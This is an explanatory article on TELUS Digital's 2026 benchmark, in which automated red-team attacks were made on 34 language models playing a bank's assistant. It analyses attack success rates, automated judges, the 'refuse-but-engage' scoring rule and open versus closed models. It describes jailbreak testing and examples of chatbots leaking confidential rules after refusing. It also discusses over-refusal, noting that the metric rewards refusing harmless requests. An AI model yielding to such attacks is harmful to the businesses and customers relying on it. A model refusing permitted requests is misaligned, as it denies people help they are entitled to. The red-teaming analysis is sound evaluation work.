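# The TELUS Digital safety benchmark of 34 AI models (May 2026) and whether open models are less safe

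## What TELUS Digital is and what a safety benchmark measures

The GenAI Safety Model Benchmark tests how easily someone can get an AI language model to break its rules. TELUS Digital (2026), a technology services company in Vancouver, released the second edition on 26 May 2026, after running more than 620,000 attacks on 34 models from ten providers. The company reported that open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, are not always less safe than proprietary ones. Attacks worked 19.9% of the time against reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and 55.1% against the other models. Small models, both open and proprietary, were consistently the easiest to exploit.

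TELUS Digital says open models are "not always less safe", but grants in the same passage that its attacks succeeded more often, on average, against open models than against proprietary ones. One good open model is enough to make "not always" true, and the company names GLM 4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which did better than many proprietary models. The company also makes a stronger claim in that passage, that the source of a model "is not what drives risk". This is a claim about causes, and one counterexample cannot establish it. *TELUS Digital Releases 2026 GenAI Safety Benchmark Covering 34 Leading AI Models*, in ISE Magazine, comes close to the stronger claim when it describes open-source models as "not inherently less secure", and that sentence omits the average.

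### The company and its testing product

TELUS Digital belongs to TELUS Corporation, a Canadian telecommunications group with more than 20 million customer connections. TELUS Digital (2025) announced on 31 October 2025 that its parent, which already held nearly 93% of the votes, had bought the remaining shares for about US$539 million and become the sole owner. The investment firm EQT (2025), which gave up its stake in the deal, said the company had started as "a traditional outsourcing business". Its services now include customer experience management (handling other companies' dealings with their customers), cloud projects, automation, AI data work and what TELUS Digital calls trust, safety and security services. It also produces training data for frontier models, the most capable models on the market.

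On 1 October 2025 TELUS Digital (2025) launched Fuel iX Fortify, a product that automates red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before somebody hostile does. Human red teams are slow and scarce, whereas Fortify runs thousands of attacks on a customer's chatbot in minutes. It can write new attacks for each session or repeat old ones to check whether a fix has held. The company sells it to people without a technical background as well as to security staff. An early user was Island Health, a Canadian public health authority whose careers chatbot must never give medical advice. TELUS Digital reported that Fortify cut the chatbot's testing time by 97%, and the sales page, TELUS Digital's *Fuel iX™ Fortify*, now includes "up to 97%" near the top.

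Researchers at TELUS Digital based the benchmark on Fortify, which includes a language model customised to write attacks. The first edition appeared in November 2025, about a month after Fortify's launch. TELUS Digital now also offers Fortify's customers an attack success rate for their own systems, calculated with the method it used on the 34 models. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how the results look.

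### A bank's chatbot and the terms of the test

TELUS Digital had every model play the part of a bank's assistant. A chatbot of this kind is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce text in reply to text. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. *620,000 AI attacks*, TELUS Digital's summary of the results for business readers, defines a small model as one with ten billion parameters or fewer.

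The model comes from outside the bank and isn't set up for the bank's needs, so the bank writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer types anything. The prompt might tell it to help with cards, accounts and opening hours and never to recommend investments. If a customer asks which shares to buy with his savings and the chatbot declines to answer, its response is called a refusal.

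An attack is a message from someone who expects the refusal and words the request so as to get round it. A single-turn attack makes the attempt in one message. A multi-turn attack continues over several and adapts to the replies. Either way, something has to decide afterwards whether the attack worked, and in a test with hundreds of thousands of replies people cannot read them all. That job goes to a judge, which may be a second language model or a fixed rule. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then a simple fraction:

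ASR = attacks judged successful ÷ attacks made

If 30 attacks out of 200 get a share tip out of the bank's chatbot, its attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. A lower ASR is better. TELUS Digital counts the prompts that "successfully bypassed a model's safety controls", which leaves the judge much discretion over what counts as a bypass. Suppose the chatbot says it cannot recommend shares, then explains what investors look for in a bank stock. The customer gets no tip, but the chatbot is still discussing a subject the bank wanted it to avoid. TELUS Digital calls this "refuse-but-engage" and counts it as a failure because it holds that a safe refusal should decline and stop. A more lenient judge would pass the same reply, which would lower the ASR even though the model had not changed.

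Chance also affects the results, because language models do not always give the same answer to the same message. Bret Kinsella, who runs the Fuel iX business, described models "that blocked an attack nine times, but failed on the tenth". An ASR is an estimate of how often attacks tend to succeed, and it is unreliable when based on only a few attempts.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, and the bank might use it again, on past conversations with customers, to make the chatbot sound like its own staff. According to TELUS Digital's *Is your AI secure or do you just hope it is?*, the page that introduces the full study, safety training weakens after fine-tuning even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A reasoning model is one trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Given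 the question about shares, it might first write that the customer wants a recommendation and that the instructions forbid one, and then reply.

### What counts as safe

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models to compare them. Most developers report results on the same few benchmarks for abilities such as general chat, but safety has never had a shared set like this. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. To address this, it tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

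Two years later, testers still choose different harms to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a safety index that deliberately starts with harms almost everybody condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right reply is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where much depends on context. Privacy is one of the areas where TELUS Digital found most models weakest. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

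The index also differs from an ASR by including harmless questions. An ASR counts only attacks, so a chatbot that refused every question, even the one about opening hours, would score a perfect 0%. Artificial Analysis asks both harmful and harmless questions and combines the two rates, giving more weight to refusing the harmful ones. Refusing harmless requests is usually called over-refusal, and a bank would notice it quickly because most of its customers are not attackers.

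### Refusals in the model and filters around it

When the bank's chatbot declines to name a share, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that work while the system is running. Trained refusals are the first kind, so they are part of the model wherever someone runs it. Filters, commonly called guardrails, are run separately by the system's operator. They screen the customer's message before the model receives it, or the reply before the customer does. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks still get through.

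In TELUS Digital's *How TELUS secured its public AI financial agent with confidence before launch*, data scientist Matheus Nunes describes a TELUS chatbot that answers the public's questions about the group's 2025 annual report. The chatbot must not recommend stocks or predict share prices. His team wrote about 100 test questions by hand and blocked the kinds of request they had thought of. Testing with Fortify then found wordings of "should I invest in TELUS" that the chatbot sometimes answered. The team replaced its list of forbidden questions with a guardrail that sorts questions by topic and blocks whole topics, and launched the chatbot after three rounds of testing.

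This is a company's account of its own product, but two details in it are useful for interpreting any ASR. Nunes's team reviewed the flagged failures by hand and judged some of them acceptable, so an attack counted as successful does not necessarily mean real-world harm. Nunes also found that the same guardrails behaved differently with a different model. The public uses the model and guardrails together, so a score for the model alone is not enough to establish how safe the combination will be.

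Providers can add filters too. A closed model is one that users can reach only through its provider's service, which can contain filters that nobody outside sees. In May 2026 *RefusalBench* put identical questions about biological research to 19 frontier models and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider had a large effect on these rates. Nearly all the strict refusals from the service of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fell under a single safety-policy code, and *RefusalBench* attributes the effect more to how users reach the models than to the models' own parameters.

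Testing a closed model through its provider's service also tests any filters the provider has added, while an open model on the tester's own machine may have none. This complicates any comparison of open and closed models. Artificial Analysis deliberately sets up its index this way because a motivated attacker would encounter the models under those conditions. The setup is reasonable for measuring exposure, but it is a poor way to find out which developers train their models better, because the score combines the effects of filters and training.

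### Open-source and open-weight

TELUS Digital uses "open-source" for models whose underlying technology is public, for anyone to use and modify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. It requires developers to release the system's parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms of release must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

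The definition does not require developers to share all their raw training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the law often allows training on data that cannot legally be shared, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Even so, few well-known models qualify. When volunteers tested the definition, OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

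Like Llama 2's developer, the developers of most models that people call open-source publish the parameters, also called weights, but not the training code or data. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer the term "open-weight". Some developers also add licence conditions that open-source software would not carry. Meta and Mistral are among the ten providers in the benchmark, so "open-weight" is the safer term for the open models it covers.

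For safety, the published weights matter more than the missing data. A bank that downloads a model can keep its customers' information on its own machines and test the model as thoroughly as it likes. It also decides whether to put any filter around the model, as does everyone else who downloads a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall those copies or make their owners install a corrected version.

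## How the 34 models were tested and what they scored

The 34 models come from ten developers. Four are American: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama). Five are Chinese: Alibaba (Qwen), Baidu (ERNIE), ByteDance (Seed), Zhipu AI (GLM) and 01.AI (Yi). The tenth, Mistral, is French. TELUS Digital classes 14 of the models as open, which leaves 20 closed. In its announcement, it mostly names model families, such as Claude or Qwen. The complete ranking, the scores by category and the detailed method are in the full study, which readers can download after filling in a form.

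The researchers had every model act as the bank's assistant and gave it a list of topics it could and could not help with. They did this because most safety benchmarks test a model on its own, whereas businesses put models inside applications, where the instructions a model is given affect how it behaves.

The bank help-desk role also means that the benchmark tests two kinds of rule. Developers generally train their models to refuse help with terrorism, but few would train a general-purpose model to refuse ordinary questions about shares, so that restriction has to come from the system prompt. The attacks test both kinds, with subjects that include terrorism, self-harm and discrimination, and Fortify's categories also include unauthorised advice. A high ASR can therefore result from weak safety training or from failure to follow the system prompt reliably, and the overall figure does not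 separate the two.

The models were tested in a simulated bank. A real bank would normally put guardrails around the model, which TELUS Digital expects to cut the risk dramatically. The company's download page promises data from "real production conditions", but its article offering customers the same test for their own chatbots is more accurate. *Fortify 15.0 shows where your models stand* says that industry benchmarks measure models as released, without a customer's controls, data or users.

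### The attacks and the judge

Fortify uses language models as both attacker and judge, according to documentation from Fuel iX, the TELUS Digital business that makes it. The attacker works from a catalogue of 153 objectives, or things someone might want to get out of a chatbot, which Fuel iX groups into 15 categories. The judge labels each reply "safe" or a "vulnerability".

The researchers tested all 34 models with the same 750 attacks, so no model did well by getting easier ones. The attacks covered 15 categories, which is 50 per category if they were spread evenly.

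Fixed prompts, however, don't change in response to the model's replies. Fortify also has a multi-turn mode, with five turns per conversation, according to Fuel iX's *User Guide*. In the benchmark that customers can run on their own chatbots, Fortify sends each stored prompt and the judge scores the response. If the researchers tested the 34 models in that way, the published scores cover only single-turn attacks, and an attacker who adapts over several turns might succeed more often.

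Any ASR also depends on how good the attacks are. TELUS Digital's *AI red teaming evidence your auditors can trust* gives the company's own measurements of how a later upgrade to Fortify changed its attacks. The share that passed a check on whether they followed their assigned tactic rose from 40.8% to 76.4%. On identical combinations of objective and tactic, the new version found about nine times as many critical failures. The benchmark came before this upgrade. The researchers may have removed weak attacks when they assembled the set, but the same 34 models would probably score worse against the newer generator.

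The benchmark has its own judge, which Fuel iX calls the GAS Judge (for "GenAI safety"). Using one judge throughout makes the scores comparable, but the judge can still make mistakes, and it may make more of them on some models than on others. PyRIT's *Refusal Scorer*, part of the documentation for a Microsoft red-teaming tool, says that judges that rate harm on a scale tend to score a plain refusal too high because it mentions the harmful thing the model is declining to do. This error would raise the harm scores of a model that spells out what it is refusing more than those of one that replies "I can't help with that".

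Fuel iX had a related problem with Fortify's ordinary judge, which had applied one level of strictness to all customers. Fuel iX acknowledges that lenient customers got false alarms while strict ones missed real failures. Customers can now correct the judge's decisions, and it uses their corrections in later sessions. The benchmark cannot allow this, because scores from differently adjusted judges would not be comparable. TELUS Digital does not report in its announcement how often the GAS Judge agrees with human reviewers.

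### Why the researchers repeated each attack

TELUS Digital reports 620,000 tests, but sending 750 attacks once to each of 34 models takes only 25,500. The researchers therefore seem to have run each attack about 24 times against each model. This is an inference from the totals, since the company's public summaries do not state the number of repetitions. Exactly 24 runs would come to 612,000 tests and 25 runs to 637,500, so the plan may have been 25, with some runs lost.

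The reason for repeating attacks appears in earlier work by the same team. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, set out to measure how much a chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next. Testers usually try each attack once and record a success or a failure. The team instead sent each attack to the target, the chatbot under test, m times, with no earlier conversation for it to draw on, and calculated a separate rate for each attack:

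ASR of one attack = successful runs ÷ m

This estimates the probability that the attack will work on any given try, which Freenor and colleagues call the attack's discoverability. They argue that attackers, who have limited time and money, are more likely to find a weakness that appears often.

They ran each of 384 attacks 50 times, for a total of 19,200 tests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, wrote the attacks, served as the target and judged the results. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while others worked much more often. Averaging the 384 rates gives about the same result as trying each attack once, so repetition does not raise or lower the overall attack success rate (ASR). It does show how much the rates vary between attacks. Two sets of attacks can have the same average even though one consists of a few dependable attacks and the other of many that rarely work.

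Freenor and colleagues acknowledge that results from one model may not apply to others. Using GPT-4o in all three roles is also a problem, because a judge may overlook the same things as a target with identical training. The 2026 benchmark is better in this respect because it has 34 different targets and a purpose-built judge.

In an Enterprise Security Tech interview, *Why ASR Distributions Are the Next Big Step in LLM Security Testing*, Freenor recommended looking at the whole spread of attack success rates because it gives a more realistic picture of risk than a single-point test. However, the figures TELUS Digital has publicised from the 2026 benchmark are averages.

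#### How precise the scores are

The team took the number 384 from the standard formula for estimating a proportion:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here n is the number of attacks, p is the proportion the testers expect to succeed, and e is the margin of error they will accept. The value of z depends on the confidence level they want, and is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting p to 0.5 gives the largest sample that could be necessary. With a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 384.16. The researchers chose 50 runs per attack mainly to save computing time, and found that more runs hardly changed the estimates.

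The same formula gives a rough idea of the benchmark's precision. If the 750 attacks were a random sample of everything Fortify could write, the margin of error for a model's overall ASR would be at most 3.6 points, and about 0.8 points for a model with an ASR near 1.3%. Repeating the attacks narrows these margins somewhat, though 24 runs of one attack reveal less about attacks in general than 24 different attacks would. Scores in a single category are much less certain, and the margin could reach 14 points in a category with 50 attacks.

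A gap of a point or two between neighbouring models in the ranking may therefore be due to chance. Comparisons between models are still a little more reliable than the margins of error suggest, because every model faced the same attacks. Those margins don't account for mistakes by the judge, which more runs would repeat.

Running an attack 24 times is much better for finding individual weaknesses than running it once. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing in a single test, but only about an 8% chance of failing 24 times in a row.

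### What a low rate means for someone who keeps trying

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The lowest attack success rate in the benchmark was 1.3%. At that rate, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 53 attempts and about a 73% chance after 100. At the highest rate, 92.9%, the chance is 99.5% after two attempts.

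These figures may not hold for a real bank. The formula is accurate only if every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, and nobody intervenes. A bank could, for example, suspend an account after the third suspicious message.

How success rates vary across attacks also matters. If ten of the 750 attacks always work against a model and the other 740 never do, its ASR is 1.3%. Someone who picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1.3% chance of success, because repeating an attack doesn't change its result. Someone who sends 100 different attacks from the set has a chance of about 76%, and someone who has read online which ten work needs only one message. If each of the 750 attacks instead works 1.3% of the time, the ASR is the same, but sending any one of them 100 times gives a 73% chance of success.

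The bank could make the first model much safer by blocking ten known prompts and close variations on them, but this would hardly help the second. Either model could have an overall ASR of 1.3%, so a bank choosing between two models with similar scores would need the rates for individual attacks.

### Replies that refuse and then engage

TELUS Digital says it counts refuse-but-engage replies as failures because somebody could misuse the extra information and because the reply could damage the reputation of the business that runs the chatbot. Milton Leal, the company's lead applied AI researcher, said that many models businesses commonly choose for their applications behave this way.

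Some of these replies are clearly failures. *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) describes chatbots from the first edition that told the user they could not help and then immediately disclosed the sensitive information, so the refusal protected nobody.

The rule is harder to defend for milder replies. Suppose a customer asks how to get into her late father's account, and the chatbot says it cannot give her access, then tells her which documents the bank needs from an executor. Or suppose a user asks about methods of self-harm, and the chatbot declines and gives the number of a crisis line. Both replies are better than a refusal alone, and a judge that fails them is penalising the model for being helpful.

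It is unclear whether the GAS Judge would fail a response that refuses a request but gives a crisis line, because TELUS Digital describes the refuse-but-engage rule in two ways. Its announcement limits the fault to giving related information that people could misuse or that could cause reputational damage, which should exclude a crisis line. Its summary for business readers defines the fault as declining and then choosing to "continue engaging with the topic", which would include giving a crisis line.

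Fortify's ordinary judge gives some idea of how strict the company can be. When customers correct that judge, they choose from a list of reasons. In that list, Fuel iX defines a sufficient refusal as one that contains only the refusal, and includes redirection among the additions that can make a refusal insufficient. A chatbot that declined to discuss shares and offered to help with a savings account could therefore fail. The GAS Judge has its own criteria, which may be more lenient.

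Other evaluators define refusals differently. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a check that counts a reply as a refusal if it gives reasons and suggests another topic, but not if it refuses at first and answers later. Under that rule, Leal's leaking chatbots would still fail, but the one that offered help with a savings account would pass. This seems closer to what a bank would want, since its human staff routinely redirect customers.

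The strict rule still has some advantages. An automated judge can check fairly easily whether a reply stops after the refusal, but it is much harder to decide whether any extra sentences could help a fraudster. A bank may also prefer a curt chatbot to one that sometimes says too much. But the ASR, unlike the Artificial Analysis index, doesn't reward helpfulness, so ending every awkward conversation doesn't hurt a model's score.

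The choice of rule can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model complies outright with 25 attacks in 100 and refuses but engages in another five, while a second complies with ten and refuses but engages in 30. TELUS Digital's rule counts both kinds of response, so the ASRs are 30% and 40% and the first model looks safer. If only outright compliance counts, the rates are 25% and 10%, and the second looks much safer. A bank that cared mainly about serious disclosures might well prefer the second model.

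TELUS Digital has the data to settle how much this matters. A chart in its summary splits each model's ASR into direct compliance and refuse-but-engage, but the accompanying text gives no figures, and the detail is in the full study. If only direct compliance counted, every model that scored below 5% would stay below 5%, and others might join them. The ranking of models with higher ASRs is much less certain. The model with the highest ASR, 92.9%, refused cleanly about 7% of the time, but it could have complied outright in nearly all the other cases or in far fewer.

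### The scores

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best. Both resisted 98.7% of attacks, an ASR of 1.3%, according to the leaderboard reproduced in Fuel iX's *User Guide*. In its announcement, TELUS Digital credits a Claude model with the lowest ASR and does not mention a tie, so Claude may have led by a margin too small to show after rounding. Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters, came last, resisting only 7.1% of attacks.

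Between these extremes the models were widely spread. Ten scored below 5%, TELUS Digital's lowest risk band, while its highest band begins at 40%. According to Fuel iX, the median model resists around 60–70% of attacks, an ASR of roughly 30–40%. This estimate comes from a walk-through of a sample report that contains errors. For example, the report's fictional chatbot blocks 9.4% of attacks and yields to 92.2%, a total of 101.6%.

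TELUS Digital also reports that most of the models popular in applications already in use were well above 40%. If the median is right, the popular models did worse than the field overall. The company does not explain in its summary how it measured popularity. Price and speed might explain the difference, since businesses often choose cheaper models for customer service.

Five of the ten models that scored below 5% were Claude models. All five are closed and they make up a quarter of the closed group, so Anthropic's results alone considerably lower the closed average in any comparison with open models. TELUS Digital names the development team's approach as one of the three strongest predictors of a model's safety, along with size and reasoning.

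OpenAI's models ranged from 9.7% to 65.7%, the widest spread of any provider, and none was among the ten best. The company attributes this to some of the models prioritising flexibility over strict safety controls. That is plausible, but the announcement reports no test of it, and OpenAI's models also differ in size and in whether they reason before answering. For a buyer, the developer's name is a poor guide to the safety of a particular OpenAI model.

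If OpenAI's 56-point spread was the widest of any developer and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.9%, any other Qwen model in the test must have scored at least 36.9%. By the same reasoning, no Gemini model can have scored above 57.3%. Alibaba's weak showing was therefore not confined to one model, unless Qwen 2.5 7B was its only model in the test.

Newer models generally resisted better than older ones, but TELUS Digital found that some high-performance models did worse than their predecessors. It does not name them in the announcement. A business that moves its chatbot to a more capable model from the same developer should retest the chatbot, even if it passed with the old model.

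#### The weakest categories

Attacks succeeded most often in the categories of privacy and personal data, fraud and financial scams, and cybersecurity. TELUS Digital found consistent weaknesses in these categories even among the top performers. Developers have made more progress against political manipulation.

The bank role may explain part of this pattern. A bank's assistant is supposed to talk about accounts, identity checks and suspicious payments, so a forbidden request about fraud can look much like a permitted one. A request for political propaganda is easier to recognise because it has nothing to do with banking. The refuse-but-engage rule could widen the difference, because a chatbot that declines to help with a scam has an obvious reason to add a warning about scams. TELUS Digital would need to run the same attacks with another role, such as a travel agent's assistant, to find out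 how much of the weakness comes from the models themselves.

Even so, a bank has the most to lose in these categories, and a model that is weak on fraud only when a bank deploys it is still a problem for that bank.

### The first edition

The models played a bank's assistant in the first edition too. TELUS Digital's *State of GenAI safety and security* gives the lowest and highest scores, and the numbers of closed models were calculated by subtraction.

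| | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 | 34 |
| Providers | 5 | 10 |
| Open models | 2 | 14 |
| Closed models | 22 | 20 |
| Lowest ASR | 1.13% | 1.3% |
| Highest ASR | 64.13% | 92.9% |

The best score changed by 0.17 points between the two editions, which is well within the margin of error. The worst score rose by almost 29 points, but the editions tested different groups of models, so the rise does not necessarily mean that safety declined sharply.

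Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B was not in the first edition, which covered only five providers, all American. Alibaba released the model in September 2024, more than a year before that edition came out. The record score therefore reflects TELUS Digital's decision to include a small, old model and does not mean that models became less safe between editions. OpenAI's highest score in the second edition, 65.7%, is close to the highest score from any provider in the first.

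Between the two editions, the number of open models rose by 12 and the number of closed models fell by two, so open models account for all the growth in the benchmark. Six of the ten providers are not American, so at least six are new. Only four are American, so at least one provider from the first edition has dropped out. Because of these changes, averages and medians are not comparable between the two editions.

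The test may have changed too. Leal reports that the most effective attack categories in the first edition succeeded more than 30% of the time on average, but harder attacks or a stricter judge would raise the scores even if the models had stayed the same.

Leal's examples also leave it unclear what counted as a leak. In one test, a chatbot gave out a simulated bank's confidential credit-scoring rules, including the exact weight of each factor. Leal does not specify whether the testers had put those rules in the chatbot's instructions or the model made them up. If the model made them up, it revealed no secret, though invented rules could still mislead a customer and get a real bank into trouble with its regulator.

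The best way to check whether the test became harder is to compare the scores of models tested in both editions. If a model scored much higher in May than in November and its developer had not changed it, the attacks or the judge must have changed. TELUS Digital marks these models' earlier scores on its chart, but the text of its summary does not give the numbers.

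## The case that open models are not less safe

Publishing a model's parameters does not change them. If Zhipu AI had kept GLM 4.7 on its own servers, about as many of the researchers' 750 attacks would have worked. The case for open models is that a model's resistance to attack depends on how its developer trained it, how large it is and whether it reasons before it answers. A developer can produce a resistant or a vulnerable model and decide separately whether to let people download it.

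The argument covers only models as their developers released them, since anyone with a copy of an open model can alter it. For those models, the benchmark fits the argument fairly well. Attacks worked 35 percentage points less often against reasoning models than against the others. TELUS Digital reports that small models failed to resist 86% of attacks and that large models failed "at a fraction of that rate", but its summary gives no number for the large models. The summary's heading for these results is "AI model size mattered more than source".

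Providers' filters may also have improved the closed models' scores, which would widen the gap between the averages without making the models themselves any safer. TELUS Digital does not explain in its announcement how it ran either the open or the closed models.

### What the press made of it

Open Source For You's *GLM 4.7 Beats Several Proprietary AI Models In TELUS Digital Security Study* (2026) carried a caption saying that the benchmark had found open-source models "No Less Safe Than Proprietary Rivals". On average, attacks succeeded more often against the open models than against the closed ones, so the caption is wrong if it is read as a claim about averages. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported this difference in its coverage of the announcement, but Open Source For You did not.

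The caption could also mean that some open models did better than many closed ones, which is true. TELUS Digital gives the example of GLM 4.7, which it describes as a large model. For a buyer, this matters more than the average for open models, because the buyer can choose which model to install. A bank that has to keep its customers' data on its own machines can install GLM 4.7 if it has the hardware to run a model that large.

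However, a model could beat several closed models and still fail against a third of attacks, since OpenAI's models alone had ASRs as high as 65.7%. The announcement has no score for GLM 4.7, and evidence on a later model from the same developer, GLM-5.2, is mixed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules) better than other Chinese open models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

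A stronger reading is that openness makes no difference to safety among models of the same size. TELUS Digital needs something like this to support its claim that a model's source does not drive risk.

### Whether size explains the average

If one group contains more small models than the other, its average will be worse even when openness has no effect. The following example shows how large the difference could be. The 86% and the totals of 14 open and 20 closed models are real, but the other numbers are invented.

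Suppose attacks succeed 86% of the time against small models and 20% of the time against large ones, whether open or closed. Seven of the 14 open models are small, but only two of the 20 closed ones. The average ASRs are then:

Open: (7 × 86% + 7 × 20%) ÷ 14 = 53%

Closed: (2 × 86% + 18 × 20%) ÷ 20 = 26.6%

A bank choosing between an open and a closed model of the same size would be no safer with the closed one, although the open models as a group look twice as easy to exploit.

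The example shows only that size could account for such a gap. A small change to the invented numbers gives the opposite conclusion. If the closed models stay the same, but only four of the open models are small and attacks work 39.8% of the time against the ten large open ones, the averages are still 53% and 26.6%. A large open model is now about twice as easy to exploit as a large closed one. Telling these two situations apart would require separate ASRs for open and closed models at each size.

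The researchers have the scores to attempt this comparison, but TELUS Digital did not include such a figure in its announcement or its summary for business readers. *GenAI safety (GAS) model benchmark*, the company's page introducing the full study, comes closest. It reports that attacks succeed far more often against small open-source models than against "large flagship models", and that the gap widens for the very smallest. But many of the flagships are closed, so the two groups differ in both size and openness, and the result cannot show which of them matters.

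Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally do not disclose how many parameters their closed models have. TELUS Digital reports that smaller models did worst among both open and proprietary models, but does not explain how it determined the size of the proprietary ones. It may have relied on product names, since developers often sell a cheaper "mini" version of a model, but a mini model could still be far above the limit of ten billion parameters. If few or none of the closed models were below that limit, the 86% figure mainly or entirely describes small open models, with few or no closed models of similar size for comparison.

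In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) make a more careful adjustment for size and release date. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and recorded how often each went along with harmful instructions. They then estimated the effects of size and release date together, allowing for differences between model families. Larger models were safer than smaller ones released at the same time, and newer models were safer than older ones of the same size. This analysis required parameter counts, so it covered only open models, 45 of them. Closed models did much better overall, but the analysis does not show how much of that advantage came from size.

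Model size does not always predict the result, either. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, on safety notices to pilots containing inserted instructions meant to mislead the model. Attack success rates ranged only from 52.9% to 63.9%, and the two largest models fell inside that range. The study is weak evidence about size because it had no matched control for this comparison and gave some models higher token limits than others. Still, if size matters on some tests and not on others, an adjustment for size that works for TELUS Digital's benchmark may not work elsewhere.

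Whether to adjust for size depends on the question. Comparing models of equal size is the better way to find out whether publishing the weights makes a model less safe. A clinic deciding whether to let its staff use open models may care more about the unadjusted average. Many people choose open models to run them on their own computers, and modest computers can run only small models, so these users face the extra risk even if openness did not cause it.

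### Chinese and Western models

TELUS Digital has publicly described one adjustment for model size, in its comparison of Chinese and Western models. The two groups differed by 7.7 percentage points on average. The company attributes almost all of this gap to the larger number of small models in the Chinese group, and found no meaningful difference after accounting for size. It also said in its announcement that leading models of similar size from North America, Europe and China performed comparably.

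The explanation is plausible, because it doesn't take many small models to produce a gap of 7.7 points. With the 86% and 20% from the example above, the two groups' shares of small models would need to differ by about 12 percentage points:

7.7 ÷ (86 − 20) ≈ 0.12

If 15 of the 34 models were Chinese (another invented number), that would amount to fewer than two extra small models. The finding is therefore fragile, because if the researchers had swapped two small Chinese models for large ones, the gap might have disappeared before they adjusted for anything.

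The finding is also somewhat relevant to openness, because several of the Chinese developers are known for their open models, while the American group includes the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If openness made models much less safe, some of that effect should appear as a difference between countries that size cannot explain. But country and openness only partly overlap, since Meta and Mistral are Western developers of open models and a developer can release both kinds. TELUS Digital would learn more by repeating the adjustment for size with the models grouped by openness, which would require no new tests.

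### How much 34 models can show

The benchmark measures each model's ASR fairly precisely because it makes so many attacks. Comparisons between groups of models are less precise because only 14 of the 34 models are open. More attacks on the same models would not fix this, just as weighing 14 people more carefully would not reveal much about the average weight in a city.

A standard formula gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between two averages:

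margin = 1.96 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models in the two groups, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores vary. Nakao and Takemoto found a standard deviation of 27.8 points across their 72 models. TELUS Digital's scores, which run from 1.3% to 92.9%, may well vary about as much. With that value, the margin is about 19 points both for 14 open and 20 closed models and for 15 Chinese and 19 Western models. Model size may explain the 7.7-point gap between countries, but the gap is well within that margin and could easily be chance.

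Adjusting for size removes some of the variation, which narrows the margin of error. In Nakao and Takemoto's analysis, open models' scores still varied by about 15 points after the adjustment for size and release date. If the same were true here, a comparison between the seven large open models and the 18 large closed ones in the first example would have a margin of error of about 13 points. A benchmark of this size could therefore miss a ten-point increase in the ASR due to openness, even though an increase that large would matter to a bank. A finding of "no meaningful difference" would be weak evidence that no difference exists.

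These margins are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent. Models from one developer tend to share training methods and data, so researchers learn less about closed models in general from five Claude models than they would from five models by different developers. Sorting the 34 models by openness, size and reasoning at once produces eight groups with an average of about four models each, and some groups may be empty. Because every Claude model is closed, no calculation can separate the effect of being closed from the effect of Anthropic's training. Pairs of open and closed models of known size from the same developer would be much more informative.

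### Results from other tests

Some open models also did better than closed ones in other organisations' tests. Stanford University's HELM project scores models on several safety benchmarks from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, collected two sets of these scores. HELM AIR-Bench covers operational, content, societal and legal risks, and HELM Safety combines five benchmarks selected by Kaiyom and colleagues. The institute had no HELM Safety scores for the Alibaba and Zhipu AI models.

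| Model | Developer | Type | AIR-Bench | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | Open | 0.79 | – |
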